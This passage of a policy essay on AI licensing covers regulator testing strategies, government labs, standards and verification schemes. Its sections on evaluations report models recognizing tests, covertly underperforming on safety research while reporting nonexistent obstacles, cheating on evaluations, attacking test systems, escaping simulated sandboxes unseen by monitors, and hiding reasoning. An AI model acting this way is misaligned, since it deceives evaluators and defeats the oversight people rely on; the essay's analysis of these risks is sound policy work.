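up to a maximum of k. N is the whole population. L is the value of the information per person in the population, divided by the expected loss from each test user.

If N is 100 million, k is 1 million, a is 0.5 and L is 0.01, the regulator should admit 250,000 users, which gives it a 50 percent chance of learning the answer. If each test user did twice as much expected damage, L would fall to 0.005, and the regulator should admit only 62,500 users, which gives it a 25 percent chance. The regulator should therefore test a riskier system on fewer users, which makes it less likely to learn the answer.

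Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society in their model, even when the law limits how much a developer can lose. But they measure the outcome by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator that is far too timid would also count as optimal. They also assume that the regulator wants only what is good for society and never worries about blame.

The result also requires that the regulator be able to undo a release. If it cannot, as with open-weight models, there is no second stage, and the regulator must approve or forbid the system based on what it already knows.

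Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a limited release that generates information, though no regulator set the size of the group. Testing on a small group is safe only if harm grows with the number of users, as their model assumes, but one terrorist among 62,500 test users could do as much damage as one among 100 million.

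The conclusion of this research has changed considerably since the first version. In November 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own. In that version, developers chose how novel to make their systems, and they chose ones that were too risky even when they knew a regulator would have to approve them. Combining mandatory testing with liability for harm came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, and it did not require developers to get approval.

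In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues introduced disagreement about the risks and described testing with approval as only second best. The March 2025 version was the first of these to conclude that testing with approval could achieve the best outcome. By then, they had removed the developer's choice of novelty from the model, so the developer arrived with a finished system. The more favorable result therefore depends partly on a narrower question. The two-stage policy works very well for a system that already exists, but the 2026 analysis leaves out how the prospect of review affects what developers build.

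### Who commits to the rule

The 2024 version also contained a policy that would have led developers to build exactly what the regulator wanted, if they had believed it. The regulator would announce that it will refuse every system whose novelty differs from the ideal level. But once a developer has spent its money on a system that is a little too novel, that system may do more good than harm, and the regulator would then do better to approve it. Developers can foresee this, so the threat fails. The threat to shut down the American car industry in the 1970s lacked credibility in much the same way.

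An uncommitted regulator can also be too demanding. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied an applicant that pays for research piece by piece to persuade an evaluator to approve a project, and applied their results to drug approval. They compared arrangements that differ in how far each side can bind itself. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), a related study of persuasion, summarizes three of these arrangements.

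| Who has the power to commit | When research stops |
|---|---|
| The applicant | As soon as the evidence is just good enough for the evaluator to approve |
| Neither side | When the evaluator is satisfied, because the applicant must continue or abandon the project |
| The evaluator | At a level of evidence that the evaluator announced in advance |

A regulator that hasn't committed to decide after a set number of tests can keep asking for more to get better evidence, because the applicant pays for them. Suppose a license is worth $100 million and each round of tests costs $15 million. A developer that trusts the regulator to decide after three rounds expects to spend $45 million, so it applies. If it expects seven rounds, it would have to spend $105 million, so it doesn't apply and the regulator gets no evidence.

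Henry and Ottaviani found that when gathering information is costly enough, society does best if the applicant has the authority. That is hard to accept for a system that might cause a catastrophe, and their benchmark counts only the interests of the applicant and the regulator. To represent everyone exposed to the risk, a regulator would at least need to treat their interests as its own. But the finding shows that more testing is not always better, even when the tests are accurate.

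*Keeping the Listener Engaged* shows that if the applicant can pause its research without abandoning the project, the evaluator can no longer force it to continue, and many different outcomes become possible. AI developers can usually pause, since they can sell older models while they wait.

A regulator can commit in advance to a rule other than a pass mark. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) considers a decision maker who knows neither what an adviser wants nor what information the adviser could supply. A 2026 revision finds that the best rule to announce in advance is always a quota, which fixes how often each decision will be made whatever the evidence shows. The adviser then cannot win more approvals by slanting the evidence. A quota makes sense for a manager who hears hundreds of similar proposals, but it would suit AI licensing badly. A few companies submit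 a few very different models each year, and the regulator might have to approve a dangerous one to fill the quota.

A published pass mark is easier to defend, but the regulator may later have good reason to abandon it. If attackers invent a new technique the week before a decision, a regulator that keeps to the mark would approve a model it knows is weak. The regulator could instead commit to a procedure, such as a fixed number of test rounds and a rule that it must apply any attack it adds to every applicant. Developers would know how long the review would last, though not exactly what it would contain.

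### When no result would be good enough

None of these models makes an unattainable standard harmless. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, if every possible system is non-compliant, the non-compliant set is closed and convex, so the theorem's condition holds. Every firm then stays out, which counts as a perfect market outcome. In the auction, no developer takes part once compliance costs more than a license and a bonus are worth to any of them.

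In the two-stage model, the regulator weighs benefits against harms instead of applying a fixed standard, but the result can still be a standard that no developer can meet. Testing reduces uncertainty without removing it, and the regulator counts what remains as expected harm. For example, if the regulator approves a system only when expected harm is at most 10 units per user, and even the best possible test result would leave it at 12, the regulator will refuse the system. The information from testing is then worthless, L is zero, and the formula gives a test group of zero. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a test always has some chance of leading to approval.

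Whether direct testing helps a real licensing regime depends on that assumption. Someone who thinks frontier AI might cause human extinction may believe that no test available today could bring the expected harm low enough. On that view, direct testing changes nothing until the science improves, and a ban is the consistent policy. Someone who worries mainly about fraud or ordinary hacking can name a failure rate and a sample that would be good enough, so direct testing could make a standard for those harms verifiable. Before a legislature pays for a government laboratory, it can ask the officials who would run it what test result would lead them to approve a model, and ask developers whether any model could achieve it.

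## What government testing has shown so far

The United States and Britain already run the kind of laboratories that direct testing would require. Their record shows how much a skilled government tester with early access can establish about a model, but not how a full licensing regime would work, because neither laboratory can refuse a release.

### Two laboratories without a veto

The American laboratory, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

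The agreements let officials test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it keeps refusing their requests. CAISI can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

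The British laboratory, AISI, dates from November 2023. It gets early access to models and removes many of the usual restrictions. It gives its findings to the developer but does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. CAISI cannot approve or ban them either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

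### What the published tests measure

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the computers in its research division, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

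| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every run it finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. No security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or a person guiding the model might have improved them, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

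If a licensing rule barred any model able to take over a network like this one, the test would be good evidence against GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be much weaker evidence under a rule about what criminals could do with the version on sale, because that version has safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would not prove that it lacked the ability, because AISI may not have found a way to bring it out.

CAISI's best-known published tests concern Chinese models, which the president's AI plan directs it to evaluate. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. That comparison is useful to officials following international competition, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe to release.

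The AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave evidence on safeguards and dangerous abilities but was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### Different testers, different months

Testers can disagree about the same model, as AISI and FAR.AI did about GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work. That may be right, but the companies wrote those documents and may have left out findings that CAISI reported.

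Results can also change with the wording of a test. AISI put models in a simulated hacking exercise to see whether they would attack outside software suppliers. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was off limits. Two competent laboratories could therefore report very different rates because one wrote clearer instructions.

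The same model can change within weeks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview a month after the original launch. The newer version solved one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so testers who ran only three attempts could well have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

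A license would therefore have to specify the version that officials tested, and officials would have to update the tests quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did so before the year ended.

### Models that recognize a test

A licensing test predicts real behavior only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had done so in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's findings. Zvi Mowshowitz noted, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

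Considering the possibility of a test is different from behaving better because of it. But a small calculation shows why regulators should care. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 1 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test, which happens 96 percent of the time. Its failure rate under examination is then

0.04 × 1% = 0.04%

and it passes a 300-trial test with no failures allowed about 89 percent of the time. Without test recognition, it would pass only 5 percent of the time. Running more trials of the same kind would mostly make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but AISI itself warns that recognition could affect its tests for sabotage.

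The evidence on underperformance, often called sandbagging, has changed considerably in a year. AISI's 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when researchers prompted them to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without openly refusing. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

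OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on improving AI's abilities. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden scoring list for the safety tasks and 16 percent for the others. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams suggested a simpler explanation, that the tasks looked suspicious to the model and it underperformed instead of refusing outright. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the effect.

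These were research tasks, not a government test of dangerous abilities. But if the wording of a task can lower a model's score by more than a third, a test that openly asks about weapons may underestimate what the model could do for someone who disguises the request.

Testers have some defenses against models that hide their abilities. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise in which one team trained models to do this and another tried ten ways of detecting it. The second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. Further training on a single correct example usually brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming. This is still fairly good news for a regulator that only needs to know what a model can do. It is harder to test whether a model will misbehave,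 and AISI describes tests for that as nascent.

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks a test's rules to reach the goal, without implying that the model means to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software that ran the test. In one case AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. It did no damage, but a licensing laboratory would have to secure its systems against the models it tests.

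Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator enforcing a limit on dangerous abilities might wrongly refuse to license it. Hidden underperformance could lead the regulator to wrongly approve a model that exceeds the limit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results and, as far as they know, have found no successful cheating in them. However, cheating significantly affected the independent evaluator METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

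### Oversight is getting harder

A regulator that cannot fully trust a test can try to watch what the model does during the test and after release. Developers commonly use a second AI system to review a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

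AISI found in December 2026 that it is becoming more difficult to monitor models by reading their reasoning, because they can solve harder problems without writing down the steps. GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take six minutes.

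AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

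A reassuring test result can quickly go out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions to alter its written reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time in long passages. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI considered this encouraging, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily hide anything in it. In a later test with shorter passages, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent.

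AISI had predicted some of this in May, after interviewing 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decline was in some ways faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is based partly on tests the institute ran before models went on sale, so direct testing at least gave the government an early warning.

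A regulator could approve a model that it cannot prove safe on condition that the developer monitors it closely. This compromise becomes less attractive if monitoring keeps getting less reliable, because a developer may be able to meet the condition with one model but not with the next. Developers might reverse the trend by training models to keep their reasoning readable or by monitoring the models' internal activity, which OpenAI is investigating.

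### What a clean result is worth

Most of the theory assumes that a regulator acts on its test results, but the American government did not clearly do so in 2026. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the government forced it off the market, but the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, several of whom had no technical role.

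By Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards, but that did not decide what happened to the model. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it anyway. A developer that studied these two cases would conclude that good test results offer little protection and that bad ones need not stop a release, so it would have less reason to spend money on improving its results.

But a clean test result should not bind a government forever. The Amazon report came after the launch, and officials needed some way to respond to evidence that the earlier tests had missed. American drug law lets the FDA withdraw an approval when new evidence shows a drug is unsafe, but the agency must normally give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately, and the company then gets a prompt hearing. Under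 a similar rule, the June suspension could still have happened, but Anthropic would have had a right to learn the reason and contest it.

### Money, staff and time

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years. AISI has almost six times CAISI's total funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 would have cost perhaps 10 to 30 percent of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

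Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million, but he thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios agreed the center could use more resources and said testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector.

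The center also had an unstable year. Its new director was dismissed in April. In June, officials including the national cyber director told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

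By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent leader. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

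More money would not remove every delay. Running GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy twelve times cost roughly $2,000 in computing, but AISI had spent five months building the network. Checking results also takes time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an AI agent may book the correct flight after making a huge mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they look at every step. The executive order allows 30 days, which is enough to run an existing test but not to build one for an unexpected ability.

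### Publishing the test or hiding it

Publishing a licensing test lets developers train their models on the questions. The cheating that AISI found makes publication riskier, since a model with internet access may look up the answers during the test. But if the test is secret, developers cannot check their models against it beforehand, and outsiders cannot check that officials gave every applicant the same test.

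Both governments already keep some test material secret. Two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro had questions the developer should not have seen in advance, and one of the two was a software test that CAISI built itself. Nobody could have trained a model on Zero Energy before its first use, so the models' success there is more convincing. The classified American test of hacking ability goes much further, because even the threshold that makes a model "covered" is secret.

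A regulator could publish its method and a set of practice requests while keeping the real test private. Suppose it writes 2,000 requests, publishes 1,000 of them at random and requires a model to handle 90 percent of the hidden ones correctly. A developer whose model scores 93 percent on the practice set has a better than 99 percent chance of passing. At 91 percent the chance is about 78 percent, so the developer would know to improve the model before applying. These estimates hold only if the developer has not trained on the practice set, so a developer that wants an accurate forecast has good reason not to.

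Some of what is needed already exists. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the software behind its evaluations, and NIST has published guidance on the statistics of testing language models. A NIST program announced in July grades models on data that developers do not otherwise have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Once a tester sends a secret question to a model on the developer's servers, it is no longer secret, because the developer could record it. The regulator could run the model on its own machines, but then the developer has to trust the government with the model file, which is very valuable. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined began work in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If this work succeeds, the regulator would not have to reveal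 its questions and the developer would not have to hand over its model.

Practice questions work less well for jailbreaks. But if the regulator published the conditions of its attack, such as the attackers' hours and access, a developer could hire its own team to attack under the same conditions. The developer could then roughly forecast the government's result, though its attackers might be less skilled than the government's or might not know a technique the government's team had recently learned.

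## Standards that can be met and checked, and what they leave out

Knowing how a test works helps a developer only if the developer also knows the passing score. China has published passing scores for chatbots since 2024.

### China's pass marks

In China, a company must register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Registration works as a license, and the application must include a safety assessment. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which specifies the assessment in unusual detail.

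| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
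| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit on refusing ordinary questions stops a company from passing with a model that answers nothing. These questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, which a cautious company might otherwise block. In April 2025 the government issued a revised version as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November and kept the main figures.

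Companies can meet the standard, since the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. They can also forecast their results fairly well. A model that refuses 97 percent of the questions it should refuse will pass the 300-question test about 98 percent of the time. The pass rate falls to 57 percent for a model that refuses 95 percent of them, and to 10 percent for one that refuses 93 percent.

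Officials still have considerable discretion. Each company writes its own question banks, so a 90 percent score may be easier to reach at one company than at another. Officials also test the models with their own questions. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked competitors for advice, made adjustments and passed after several months.

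The tests cover 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Under TC260-003, companies are also supposed to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but the standard contains no test for these dangers. A 90 percent pass mark would be useless for them, because a model that gave a working recipe for a nerve agent in one answer out of ten would be a disaster.

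### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets few numerical requirements. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and what that means is defined mainly in harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may prove compliance another way, but it must then show for itself that its product meets the requirements.

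Toy safety is a case where standards work well. EU law requires that toys not choke children. The toy standard tests for this with a small metal cylinder, roughly the width of a toddler's throat. No part of a toy for children under three may fit inside it, which a manufacturer can check in seconds.

No equivalent of the cylinder exists for hiring software. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and its first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, about nine months before companies had to comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

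The Commission then proposed to postpone the rules until it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. The rules now take effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they must comply from that date even if the standards aren't ready, in which case each company must decide for itself what "appropriate" means.

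Harmonized standards move discretion from the official who handles a case to the committee that writes the standard. Companies supply many of the committee's experts, although the European Commission can decline to recognize the standard. Companies usually have to buy the standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled for two nonprofits that wanted free access to four standards, including several for toys, because the public has an interest in knowing what the law requires.

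The high-risk rules also miss dangers that don't depend on a listed use. An EU code of practice from July 2025 covers the most capable general-purpose models, but it lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable.

### Promises that companies write themselves

Similarly, California's SB 53 requires each large developer to follow a safety framework that it wrote itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices while the government checks their claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes the law's requirements as largely public reporting.

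SB 53 holds companies to standards they write themselves, which any company can meet, so it cannot become a de facto ban. Compliance is also fairly easy to check. If a company promises in its framework to test for biological weapons abilities before each release, it either ran that test or didn't. The California Legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although a public finding that it broke its own safety promises might hurt more.

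The developer keeps most of the discretion. It chooses the tests and decides which results would be concerning, and it can revise the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, the drafters dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents. The attorney general therefore has to rely mostly on what the company publishes and what employees report.

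AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive if the aim is to collect evidence, and Ziosi and colleagues also present the law as a first step that should inform later ones. But a developer with a weak framework can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

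### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a framework, because the developer must argue that its precautions are enough. Britain has used safety cases as a licensing tool since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of an offshore installation must get the regulator to accept its safety case before operating.

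British regulators combine this with a rule that makes the standard attainable most of the time. They generally regard a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as low enough to leave alone. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A company that does everything reasonable therefore passes, unless its risk is still above the upper limit.

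For an AI model, the argument might include an estimate like this one. Suppose that each year 1,000 people would ask a model to help them start an epidemic, that 1 in 200 would get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 5,000 of those would succeed because of the model's help. The expected number of epidemics per year is

1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5,000 = 0.001

or one every thousand years. Expert attackers can help estimate how often people get past the safeguards. The other two figures are close to guesses, and if 1 in 500 succeeded instead of 1 in 5,000, the answer would be ten times worse. A test score would hide this weakness, while a safety case shows the reviewer exactly which number to dispute.

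The reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the argument. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability arguments are the easiest to support with tests, but developers are already losing the ability to make them as models improve. Control arguments depend heavily on monitoring, which AISI found is getting harder. If developers can no longer make either kind of argument, reviewers will have to assess arguments based on a model's character or another model's judgment, and few of them would know how to check either.

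A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a fuel fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. A contractor had prepared a safety case for the plane, and officials had accepted it. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish." The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model has a similar temptation to assume the model is safe, and a commercial reason to do so.

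### Licensed private verifiers

Governments have trouble hiring people who can judge such arguments. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets as a way around this. Under their proposal, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private firms to regulate developers to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these firms, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government revokes the license of any firm that fails to deliver the results.

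Standards that require a result suit harms that happen often. If a standard limits successful fraud, officials can count the frauds among each firm's clients and find out which firms are lax. But if it requires that no model help cause an epidemic, every firm will have a perfect record until such an epidemic happens, so officials can't use those records to identify lax firms beforehand. The government must then judge firms by their methods, which takes the expertise it had hoped to get from the firms.

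Developers may also pick the most lenient firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many bonds with the top rating turned out to be nearly worthless. Clark and Hadfield rely on government oversight to prevent this. Anthropic has suggested that an agency rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers.

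Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer that chose to be certified by a licensed private body would get a safe harbor from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the government revoked a body's license, the developers that body had certified would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless bodies.

A safe harbor weakens the incentive to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $30 million a year, so it gets certified for $10 million. It then finds another safeguard that would cost $2 million and prevent $8 million of harm. An uncertified developer would install the safeguard to avoid paying the damages, but the certified one is already protected from those lawsuits and would save nothing. The verifier would have to notice the safeguard and require it. Supporters can answer that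 few companies would volunteer for certification without some protection, and that juries are poor judges of AI safety.

California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's idea. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* notes that certification under an earlier version might have protected developers in civil suits. The bill became law in September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records, and requires the state to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill that summer that the state had never required independent AI audits, although several bills had proposed doing so.

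The verifiers' independence is already in question. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the nonprofit METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The model METR used for the work came from the same family as the models that broke in. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong, but a licensing system would greatly increase the pressure on auditors.

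### Permission that grows or lapses

A regulator that cannot verify safety in advance can grant limited permission and extend it as evidence arrives. The FAA did this with twin-engine airliners. American rules long kept these planes within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began allowing two hours to airlines whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 engine hours. In 1988 it allowed three hours if the rate was below about once in 50,000. By the rule of three, an airline would need 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown to show that it met the stricter limit. About 20 busy twin-engine planes can log that many in a year.

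The FAA needed little discretion here because it had announced the engine shutdown rates it required, and the airlines generated the evidence on flights they were already allowed to make. An AI regulator could copy this for common failures. It might admit a million users to a new model and open it to everyone if fewer than one conversation in a million led to a confirmed harm. But an engine shutdown is a small accident, since the plane can land safely on its other engine. Shutdowns are also a known sign of larger accidents, whereas nobody knows which small AI failures, if any, predict a catastrophe.

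Approvals can also expire. The EU lets some urgently needed drugs on the market before the evidence is complete, on a conditional license that the company must renew every year. A license for an AI model could lapse after six months unless the model withstood the latest attacks. Attackers may invent a new method the day after a model is approved. Retesting would help with this, but it could come up to six months later.

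If licenses expired every six months, an official with a grudge would get a new chance to act against a developer at each renewal. Officials may also not dare to let a license lapse when hundreds of millions of people use the model, just as nobody believed that the government would shut down the American car industry. And an expired license would not stop people from using copies of an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

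### Rules that wait until companies can comply

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have proposed that some AI rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. For example, a legislature could require detailed safety reports from every developer once an agency finds that an AI system can prepare an adequate report for less than $1,000. Small companies would then never bear the compliance costs that lead people to object to such rules today.

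Software that writes safety reports for almost nothing makes a standard cheaper to meet, but it doesn't help if the report requires evidence that nobody has. The regulator would also have to check the AI's work thoroughly, since OpenAI discovered that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research.

A legislature can deal with an unattainable standard by delaying the rule until somebody has shown how to meet it. The condition needs careful wording. The trigger in California's first microstamping law for handguns depended on patents, when it should have depended on whether the technology worked.

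The rule doesn't protect the public until the trigger is met. The companies best placed to develop a way of complying would then have to comply, so they have reason to be slow. Technology forcing gives them reason to hurry, but it risks a ban if they fail. A legislature could use a trigger with a deadline, as the European Commission did, for a rule about modest harms, where waiting does little damage.

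### Three proposals without a pass mark

Three prominent proposals from the second half of 2026 would each let somebody stop a frontier model, but none states a number or describes a result that would be good enough for the model to go ahead.

| Proposal | Who would set the standard | What happens if no model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (July) | A standards body that the industry funds and the government backs | Not addressed; once the test was mandatory, no new frontier model could enter the US market |
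| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (November) | A government agency, such as CAISI | The agency could block training and release until one did |
| California's expert report (November) | The state, with licensed verifiers turning its standards into tests | A court could make further development depend on showing compliance |

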